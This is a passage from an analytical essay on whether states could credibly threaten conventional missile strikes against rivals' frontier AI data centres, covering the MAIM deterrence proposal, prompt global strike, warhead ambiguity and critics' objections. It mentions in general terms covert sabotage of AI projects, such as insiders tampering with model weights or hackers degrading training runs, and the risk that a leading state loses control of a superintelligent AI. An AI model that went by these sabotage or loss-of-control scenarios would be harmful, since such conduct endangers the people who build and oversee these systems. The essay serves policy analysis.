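# Could any state credibly threaten non-nuclear strikes to disable a rival's frontier AI effort?

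## Background: prompt strike, warhead ambiguity and AI deterrence

Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Most of the sabotage they have in mind is covert or digital, but the last resort is an open attack with conventional weapons on data centres in the rival's territory. The United States and China, the two states at the centre of the discussion, both have nuclear arsenals. Since the early 2000s, American defence planners have worked on the related problem of how to hit a distant target quickly with a non-nuclear missile without the other side mistaking it for a nuclear one.

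### Frontier AI efforts and why rivals fear them

A frontier AI effort consists of the chips, data centres, staff, software and model weights with which a state or its companies build the most capable AI systems. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them in effect has the model. Training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, known as "compute", performed on many chips at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the compute used to train a model has a correlation of over 95% with its scores on standard benchmarks, and that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Data centres therefore attract attention as possible targets, and they are large, hot and hard to hide. Destroying one may not destroy the weights and code, because copies can survive elsewhere.

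Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (who formerly ran Google) and Alexandr Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) argue that another country's data centres can look like a threat because the leading state might lose control of a very powerful AI, endangering every other state, or keep control and become an adversary its rivals may be unable to resist. The three distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that removes it, for instance by revealing where nuclear submarines and mobile launchers are.

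A small lead becomes dangerous through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies together sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises would not help much, since Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that American superintelligence was for peaceful use.

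All of this is forecast, and some analysts dispute it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Yet even Wildeford begins *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with the question of what a country might do if it learned that its rivals were rapidly developing superintelligence. For deterrence, the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage matters more than whether that fear is accurate. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has given rivals some grounds for it by suggesting a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues regard that as an open bid for monopoly that China would not passively accept.

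Their own answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it nears completion, escalating from espionage to cyberattack to physical strikes on data centres. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also think MAIM already exists, with or without a treaty, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. On this view, governments need only recognise the situation and keep it stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, accepting inspections and agreeing not to fortify the sites. The hoped-for result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence while states learn to verify one another's conduct. In a 2023 *TIME* article, the AI researcher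 Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a related idea, an international moratorium whose members would bomb any data centre that broke it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes that proposal as its starting point.

### Denial and punishment

*Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography from the Royal Australian Navy, traces the definitions of deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment to about 1960. Deterrence by denial dissuades a rival by making its project fail, or look likely to fail. The usual example is a border force large enough to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the project possible but threatens harm afterwards, such as severe sanctions or nuclear escalation. Most classic studies find denial more reliable, according to Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), a review for the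 RAND Corporation. Troops in an invader's path are hard to misread, but an aggressor can persuade itself that the other side won't carry out a punishment that is risky for both.

A disabling strike, meaning an attack meant to stop or long delay a rival's AI effort, is denial by purpose. Threatening things that have nothing to do with AI is punishment, and the MIRI essay notes that the top of the MAIM ladder does this. Even a strike aimed only at the AI effort differs from ordinary denial. Troops on a border deny by being there and fight only if the other side attacks, whereas a state that wants to deny a rival superintelligence has to open fire itself, on the rival's soil, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The textbook reasons for finding denial credible therefore don't carry over automatically. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggression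 and the sabotage is self-defence. An attacker may well justify a strike that way, but it would still be the one to fire first.

### Missiles, gliders and aircraft

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for the first few minutes of flight, then lets its warhead coast along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere, until it falls on the target. Long-range ones travel at roughly one to five miles a second, and a missile based in the United States can reach any point on Earth within an hour. Satellites can detect the launch, and ground radars can then pick up the warhead high on its arc. Because the path is so regular, the state under attack can estimate where the warhead will land.

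A boost-glide weapon also launches on a rocket, but it soon re-enters the upper atmosphere and glides to its target without power, manoeuvring on the way. The press usually calls these weapons "hypersonic", meaning faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* argues that the label is misleading because ballistic missiles have always flown that fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also says that a glider is no faster than a ballistic warhead. The glider differs in its ability to change course.

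Flight through air at such speeds heats the vehicle to as much as 3,000° Fahrenheit, and the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* estimates that gliders would cost about a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range fitted with manoeuvrable warheads. In *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Acton (2013) points out that early-warning satellites would detect a glider's launch, but that it would then fly too low for early-warning radars to follow. For much of the flight, a state that relied on radar would know that something was coming but not where it was.

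Cruise missiles fly within the atmosphere under engine power, much like small pilotless aircraft. Most are slower than sound and take hours to cover distances that a ballistic missile covers in minutes. They are also cheaper, and a stealthy one may evade both early-warning systems and air defences, whereas ballistic missiles and gliders cannot evade early warning at launch. Hypersonic cruise missiles have engines that sustain their speed, which Wright and Tracy note distinguishes them from unpowered gliders, but Acton expected the American designs of 2013 to have ranges under about 1,500 km.

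Bombers are the slowest option and the most exposed. They can take several hours to arrive even from bases near the fighting, and a target deep inside a large country lies behind layers of air defence. They put crews at risk and depend on tanker aircraft for long flights. Unlike ballistic missiles, however, they can wait near a target before striking.

Many of these weapons are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an observer cannot tell which from the flight. Warhead ambiguity is the attacked state's uncertainty, before or after launch, about which type a weapon carries. Past practice adds to this uncertainty. American long-range ballistic missiles have only ever carried nuclear warheads, and Russia's Avangard glider carries one, while the Congressional Research Service knows of no American glider meant for nuclear use.

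### What prompt global strike was for

In 2003 the US Department of Defense identified a new mission of hitting any place on the globe with a non-nuclear weapon within about an hour, even where the United States had no forces stationed nearby. It became known as conventional prompt global strike (CPGS). Acton found four uses under consideration a decade later: killing terrorists, destroying anti-satellite weapons (China's above all), suppressing air and coastal defences, and preventing a new nuclear state such as North Korea from using its arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021) recounts five scenarios that a Pentagon advisory panel drew up in 2009. These included a meeting of terrorist leaders in a neutral country and a shipment of nuclear material to one, but the missions never included AI sites.

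The omission is unsurprising given the dates, but it bears on how far the CPGS experience applies. Many CPGS targets were fleeting, such as terrorist meetings and mobile launchers. Data centres do not move, and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that hypersonic weapons are mainly useful against threats that are both well defended and extremely time-sensitive. Whether an AI project is time-sensitive depends on how fast an intelligence recursion would run. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, in which case saving an hour of flight time would hardly matter. The MIRI essay presents a recursion too fast for any response as a serious possibility. A fast missile would then be little help unless the decision to fire it were equally fast.

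Warhead ambiguity, by contrast, is a problem whatever the target. It came to dominate the CPGS debate in 2006, when the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles and members of Congress worried that Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear weapons.

### Four conditions for a credible threat

A credible threat is one the rival believes would be carried out and would work. Mazarr says this requires capability and will, and insists that the rival's perception of both matters more than the facts. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, added reassurance. As Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises it, the rival must believe that it will escape the penalty if it complies. The MIRI essay expands these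 requirements into a seven-point checklist. Three points concern red lines, meaning whether anyone can define the forbidden activity, detect it and communicate the limit. The others are capability, will, a penalty larger than the gain, and a rival that responds to penalties.

Red lines trouble every form of AI sabotage, from hacking upwards. For a non-nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival in particular, capability and will come down to four conditions:

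1. The strike would disable the effort. Destroying buildings is not enough if the rival can carry on elsewhere or rebuild before the delay matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of AI races, notes that deterrence fails if adversaries cannot do sufficient damage to the project that worries them most.

2. The attacker can reach the targets. This takes range and a way through the defences, and it takes knowledge of what to hit. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in 2007 that prompt global strike would need "very convincing intelligence" before any attack, and perhaps intelligence that the government could show to the public afterwards.

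3. The victim would not take the strike for a nuclear attack. Uncertainty about the warhead is the best-known danger here; doubts about which country a weapon is heading for, and what it is meant to hit, add to it. The danger is greatest if the victim's forces can launch on warning, firing nuclear weapons once sensors detect an attack and before it lands. An attacker who expects such a mistake has a strong reason to hold back, and the rival knows it. Acton saw a possible benefit as well, since the prospect of rapid, unpredictable escalation raises the perceived cost of war. In the AI case that prospect would frighten the state making the threat as much as the state racing ahead.

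4. The attacker would go through with it despite retaliation, including retaliation that stays below the nuclear level. There are threats a state would rather not fulfil, as Schelling observed, and a rival that senses this may call the bluff. The likely reply is itself hard to judge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats the lack of a clear American posture on deterring theft of AI models and attacks on AI infrastructure as a significant gap. It suggests commitments to specific responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

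None of the four has to hold with certainty. Mazarr notes that NATO's Cold War forces in Europe were too weak to stop a full-scale Soviet attack but still helped to deter one, because they ruled out a quick and easy victory. The MIRI essay allows that a cautious government might likewise abandon an AI project if the chance of losing it were high enough. It also warns that leaders who believe their country's survival depends on getting to superintelligence first may accept risks they would normally refuse.

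## The case that the threat is credible

If the race to superintelligence is a matter of survival for the leader, it is for every other state too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore conclude that the states falling behind will do what they can to stop the leader's project.

### Why a rival would act

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a threatened state gains nothing by waiting to see whether a rival keeps control of its superintelligence, since either outcome would endanger it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that no single weapon need be decisive. They fear that a state with superhuman scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else. They think this gap would be unbearable for the weaker side, whereas most military gaps are harmful but bearable.

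AI companies give governments reason to worry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI has speculated about getting a decade's research done in a year, or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Company chiefs have commercial reasons to say such things, but a defence ministry that plans for the worst case will probably not dismiss the forecasts entirely.

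Some means of sabotage would exist whatever leaders thought about superintelligence. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands prepare attacks on rivals' networks even when little is at stake. This may be the strongest part of the argument, since it doesn't require much foresight. But it applies only to spying and hacking, because a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory needs a decision by the attacker's top leaders.

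Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect this to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

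A government's motive to strike depends on whether it fears a rival's AI project more than the war a strike might start. Suppose it thinks the project, left alone, has a 30% chance of ending its independence, and that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Suppose it also regards nuclear war as being as bad as losing its independence. Striking then lowers its total risk only if the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war is below about one in six. Hendrycks and his co-authors give no such numbers, but their case needs the danger from the project to be large and the risk of war to be small. Anything that makes a strike look like a nuclear attack raises the risk of war.

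### Why the project would be exposed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A state that wanted to protect its project would therefore have to bury it, and they think a state that did so would lose the race. Building underground can take three to five times as long, so a data centre that would ordinarily take two years would take six to ten. It could also cost several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling a very large computer underground is difficult, and so is replacing its chips when better ones come out. Rivals could also attack the site during construction.

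Building under rock would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees either. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take time and effort that the state needs for the race itself. Fortification would also hurt the state politically, because in their view a state that refuses inspections and fortifies its facilities has confirmed its hostile intentions.

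The argument requires only that some weapon get through, hypersonic or not. It also concerns only the destruction of buildings, not how much delay their loss would cause. Still, if the burial estimate is even roughly right, a state can't make its project safe from missiles without falling years behind, so the threat would slow the project even if no one carried it out.

### From espionage to open hostilities

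Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the means of sabotage on an escalation ladder. They expect states to start at the bottom, with espionage, because an attacker has to learn what the project is and how far along it is.

With that knowledge, a state can turn to covert sabotage. Planted or blackmailed insiders might tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories. Hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The victim may spend months attributing the problem to its own engineers' mistakes. As a precedent, proponents cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010.

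An overt cyberattack disrupts the power or cooling on which a data centre depends, and the victim can tell that it was attacked. If that fails too, some leaders may contemplate kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks on the data centres, on the ground that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse. Beyond such strikes, a state could move to broader hostilities by climbing the escalation ladders it already has for other conflicts or by threatening assets unrelated to AI.

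The argument is that strikes are probably unnecessary because spying and hacking are easy. This limits what it can show about whether a missile threat is credible. If spying and hacking work, the threat of a strike doesn't need to be credible. If they fail, the most likely reason is that the racing state has secured its networks, screened its staff and decided to press on. The attacker would then be making its most dangerous threat when its opponent is best prepared.

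Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ladder can work even on such an opponent. With each step, rivals show the racing state how alarmed they are and that they are willing to go further. By tying the severest threats to the riskiest activities, above all an intelligence recursion, they can steer it towards safer methods even if it won't stop. The state also has to spend on protection whether or not an attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would carry on regardless of the consequences once it foresaw this response. That is a prediction about how leaders would behave, and no government has yet been in a position to test it.

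### Preemption instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation. Each side needs a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be fired afterwards, and must know whom to fire them at. Some critics argue that MAIM does not meet these requirements.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM, states disable an AI project when they see it as an imminent threat, not in retaliation for an attack, so they need no second-strike force to make their own threat credible. Nor does deterrence require being able to establish who carried out an attack. A government deciding whether to start a dangerous project only has to expect that someone will disable it, and if several rivals have the means and the motive, it may not matter much which of them would do so. Their model is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

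The argument is good for covert sabotage but weakens as attacks escalate. Satellites can detect a long-range missile launch, so the victim would probably know within minutes who had fired. Although the attacker needs no second-strike capability, the victim may have one. China or the United States could lose all its data centres and still have its nuclear forces. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its case is a poor guide to how the United States would act against a state that could retaliate with them.

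"Preemption" is also a generous term for a strike on an unfinished AI project. Strategists usually use it for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and "prevention" for striking while the danger is still forming. Such a strike looks more like prevention, unless one shares Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the bid for dominance is itself the attack. Much of their confidence that governments could justify a strike depends on that view.

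*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat doesn't need an exact trigger. It holds that an intelligence recursion would clearly warrant disruption, and that some vagueness can be useful short of that point. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

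### Jacob Stokes's recommendations and the headlines

The idea moved closer to US policymakers in August 2026, when Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a prominent Washington think tank. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stokes defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive, but supposes that it is imminent or already here and asks what would follow for the United States and China.

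One of his nine recommendations is that American policymakers "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The others include technical tracking of progress towards AGI, diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. Neither the executive summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing.

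The body of the report discusses military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Wilkins also quotes a milder passage, in which Stokes considers how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article on Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report's judgment that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

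The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, drew wide attention to the report after Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, relays the newspaper's account. Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes before China had AGI, and said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), on the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞, instead reports that the agencies would need the intelligence to judge whether extreme measures were necessary, in which case they could conclude that a strike was a bad idea.

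Stokes advised the government to study intervention, with bombing among the options and a warning attached. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), which carried the Hong Kong paper's headline, is close to this if "consider" is given its full weight. Other outlets dropped the word. TechRadar ran the story by Collins (2026) under a headline that began "Bomb Chinese data centers" and attributed the instruction to Stokes. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, the OECD's AI-generated entry in an incident database, presented the option as a proposal and described critics of "the recommendation". 华侨网 also wrote of a proposal but noted that a think tank's report is not American policy.

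The distortion matters for deterrence because a threat's effect depends on what the rival believes. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, took the idea seriously, pointing to Stokes's time in government. 蕃新聞 reports that Hu wrote that China should regard a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. Hu called nuclear forces China's final card and said the purpose of such talk was to prevent a war. He holds no office that would let him carry any of this out, but his reaction suggests that at least some prominent Chinese commentators find an American strike conceivable, which supports the case for credibility. It also suggests that they would want to retaliate with far more than an attack on AI, which weakens that case.

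Stokes only partly agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and he warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. Both points weaken the motive for a desperate strike. An exercise could help officials prepare by making them decide in advance what evidence would move them to act and what they would do. RAND already runs similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes participants facing an AI-related security crisis and working through its implications with a simulated National Security Advisor. Such exercises can show whether officials have a plan, but they reveal much less about whether a president would carry it out.

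### The danger of a nuclear misreading

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize that sabotage could escalate by mistake. They want each side's readiness to disable AI projects to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage, such as a cyberattack, and escalates needlessly.

Common knowledge of the threat might help a government interpret an incoming missile a little. If it had heard the threat spelled out and had just suffered cyberattacks on the same project, it would have some reason to guess that the missile was aimed at its data centres. But it would have to guess within minutes, using sensors that can detect a launch but not what a warhead contains, and *Superintelligence Strategy* offers no way for it to check. Building data centres far from cities, as the paper advises, would reduce deaths, but it would reassure the victim only if the victim could tell where the missile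 was heading. That is especially hard with a hypersonic glider, which belongs to the class of weapon the paper names when it calls data centres indefensible.

Hendrycks and Khoja mention "conventional kinetic attacks" only to explain why data centres are exposed, and they do not discuss how such an attack would look to the targeted state. Yet they rely on that state interpreting it correctly. They write that where other communication has failed, early escalations themselves serve as a message that the rival has crossed a line. They defend vagueness about when a state would act, which a government can choose and adjust, but neither side controls the uncertainty about what a missile in flight is carrying.

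Stokes comes closer to the problem, since he expects that strikes could lead to a general war. But that war could start even if China knew exactly what had hit it. The American generals whom Hendrycks and Khoja cite were discussing a nuclear response to an attack they would know was non-nuclear.

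## The case that the threat is hollow

Most of MAIM's critics accept that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous but doubt that a threat of sabotage would stop it, and some doubt that any government would carry out the threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND set out much of this case in a 2025 commentary, which Wildeford and Delaney drew on. Mazarr has since restated the case more sharply and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

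### Whether giving up costs less than an attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that halting one's own AI programme carries "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, since the state loses the programme either way (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). If they are right, a racing state has no reason to stop even when it is certain that its rival would otherwise strike, and any chance that the strike fails or never comes is a reason to continue.

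Suppose a racing state gains V by finishing, keeps S if it stops, and suffers extra harm P, such as a wider war, if it is successfully attacked. If q is the chance that an attack comes and succeeds, racing is worth (1 − q)V − qP, and the state does better to stop only if q exceeds (V − S)/(V + P). In the RAND objection, S and P are zero, so q would have to exceed 100% and no threat could deter the state. But if V is 100 and S is 40, any q above 60% is enough. If P is also 50, any q above 40% is enough.

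The best reply is therefore that S is well above zero. The most severe threats would apply to an intelligence recursion, so a state that complied could keep an ordinary AI industry. If its rival's projects were equally exposed, it would also have some assurance that the rival was holding back. But proponents of MAIM think the winner of the race might dominate everyone else, which would make V very large. If V rises to 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the required chance of success rises to about 91%. The prospect of domination that would lead rivals to strike would also give the racing state a strong reason to carry on.

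Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in the MIRI essay, doubting that sabotage can achieve much. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to the last good copy if someone tampers with one. Even Stuxnet, the usual precedent, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises Abecassis has taken part in, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, but both sides kept going, only more slowly. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample, but has yet to see a game in which espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. Abecassis infers that a threat strong enough to deter would have to include punishment (P in the formula), which carries the much higher risk of escalation that denial is supposed to avoid.

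Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only has to delay superintelligence, not prevent it for good. This is a fair defence of low-risk sabotage, which might be worth doing for a few months' delay, but a weaker defence of bombing, because a government that risked war with a nuclear power would want to do more than slow its rival.

### Attackers can be deterred too

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and they judge that AI sabotage lacks four of them. With nuclear weapons, both sides know which act would bring retaliation, can see an attack coming, can tell who launched it, and understand the whole arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney are unsure whether AI sabotage shares the other three features, which are that enough weapons would survive to strike back, that they would get through, and that they are hard to lose control of.

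Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM rests on preemption, not retaliation, which answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though events have strained its textbook assumptions. But a preemptive attacker still has to recognise a dangerous project and expect the attack to work, and its rival has to believe the threat.

The reply also leaves unsolved what Wildeford and Delaney call the biggest problem, which is that the victim may be able to deter the attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the American power grid, too, the would-be saboteur was the state that held back. A Chinese government considering hacking American data centres would be in the same position, and one considering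 missile strikes would have more to fear.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes a related contrast between a nuclear standoff and an AGI race. In the nuclear model, a state strikes first only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a fixed cost of acting. With I at 10, D at 100 and π at one half, the prize must exceed 120, and if D is 1,000 it must exceed 1,020. In the AGI model, D drops out because waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives a state no more reason to wait. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to restore restraint by giving the racing state a loss that it could avoid by holding back. The saboteur, however, is still in something like the nuclear standoff, where the prospect of a worse war makes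 striking less attractive.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has experienced it. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's leading AIs were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

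Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat "unilateral and coercive", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence. Both descriptions could be accurate. But for the threat to deter, the rival would have to share enough of the attacker's view to expect the attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now regard training an AI model as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. The change of norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would have to reach both governments before the crisis.

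Delaney later put numbers on these doubts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney sees a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

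The figures are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that they affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. They also cover every kind of sabotage. Delaney thinks China is far less likely to use missiles than hackers, so the chance of a credible missile threat must be lower than the total of one in four. That total is still high for an idea that critics call unworkable.

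### Where the red line would lie

If only an intelligence explosion would justify a strike, a rival has to recognise one in time. Abecassis objects that fully automated AI research is about the latest point at which anyone could draw a red line. The systems that write ordinary software could also be used to develop their own successors, and a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal might follow soon after. A foreign government would have to notice the change, decide what it meant and act, perhaps within days or weeks.

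Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards the forbidden activity in steps too small to justify an attack. AI systems would do a slightly larger share of the research each month, and no single month would look like the start of a recursion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering.

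Setting the line earlier creates other difficulties. It would catch a great deal of ordinary development, because a model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training with further tuning and better tools.

Scientists have had similar trouble defining a red line. In 2024 an international group that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which has Chinese and Western co-authors, notes that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. Chinese and Western scientists therefore agree to some extent on the danger, but not yet on a test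 that an intelligence agency could apply.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion lasting months to years would leave rivals time to act, and they defend vague red lines by comparison with the law. They say the law relies on words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which largely avoids them, is unusually fragile. They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. Delaney compares vague red lines to NATO air defence. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire.

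These comparisons show that vague rules can influence behaviour, but they are less useful for understanding a decision to bomb. Courts settle doubtful cases one at a time and can correct one another, and a NATO country that wrongly shoots down a drone has a diplomatic problem. A government that bombed another nuclear power's data centres over a doubtful case could not easily undo the consequences.

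The critics also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Abecassis fears a recursion too fast to stop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and any advantage a state could use. The threat would come too late in a fast transition, and in a slow one nobody would have much reason to carry it out. Delaney points out that MAIM needs a transition between these extremes, slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks months to years might qualify, and much of Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on that estimate.

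*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of attack to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that governments won't rush into inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. It would if rivals could already see enough to strike with good cause, or were prepared to strike on suspicion. The RAND researchers worry most about a readiness to strike on suspicion. Abecassis would prefer a line that outsiders can observe more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

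### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold focuses on this weakness in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Proponents of MAIM would mainly watch computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold argues that new algorithms, new architectures and better use of data may matter as much, and outsiders cannot see them in overhead imagery. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to build than its American counterparts.

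Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. In the days and weeks after the test, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive debris on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw corroborating intelligence. Superintelligence will probably leave no such physical trace, and governments may recognise it only gradually.

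The surprise about DeepSeek was how cheaply a follower could catch up, but a state attempting a recursion would need thousands of AI systems running at once, which Hendrycks believes its rivals could detect. They would still have to work out what those systems were doing, and Arnold gives an example of how they could get it wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a new model architecture that did put China ahead. Spreading research over many laboratories and sites makes both errors more likely, as would disinformation meant to make a programme look less advanced.

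Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they say the AI race creates this danger with or without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They expect MAIM's inspections, talks and checks on the location of chips to reduce these dangers. Arnold answers that some of the AI-assisted verification tools MAIM relies on do not exist yet, and might arrive only after AI has crossed the critical thresholds.

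MAIM probably did not create the problem of telling how close a rival is to superintelligence. But a government that can't tell has poor grounds for starting a war, and its rival will know that.

Uncertainty might also push states to strike early. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so feels pressure to attack first. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the strike, which gives the rival another reason to strike early. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

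An attack in those circumstances is believable, but the threat would lack the reassurance that Schelling said a threat needs. If a nervous government might mistake a cloud-computing project for a frontier AI effort and bomb it, its rival gains less by holding back.

The United States would probably find it harder to learn about Chinese AI projects than China would to learn about American ones. Arnold considers security at American laboratories "shockingly lax", while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Openly released Chinese models reveal something, but not what laboratories have kept private. An American strike on Chinese AI, the option Stokes wants officials to study, would therefore rest on worse information than a Chinese strike on American AI.

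### Protecting AI projects instead of exposing them

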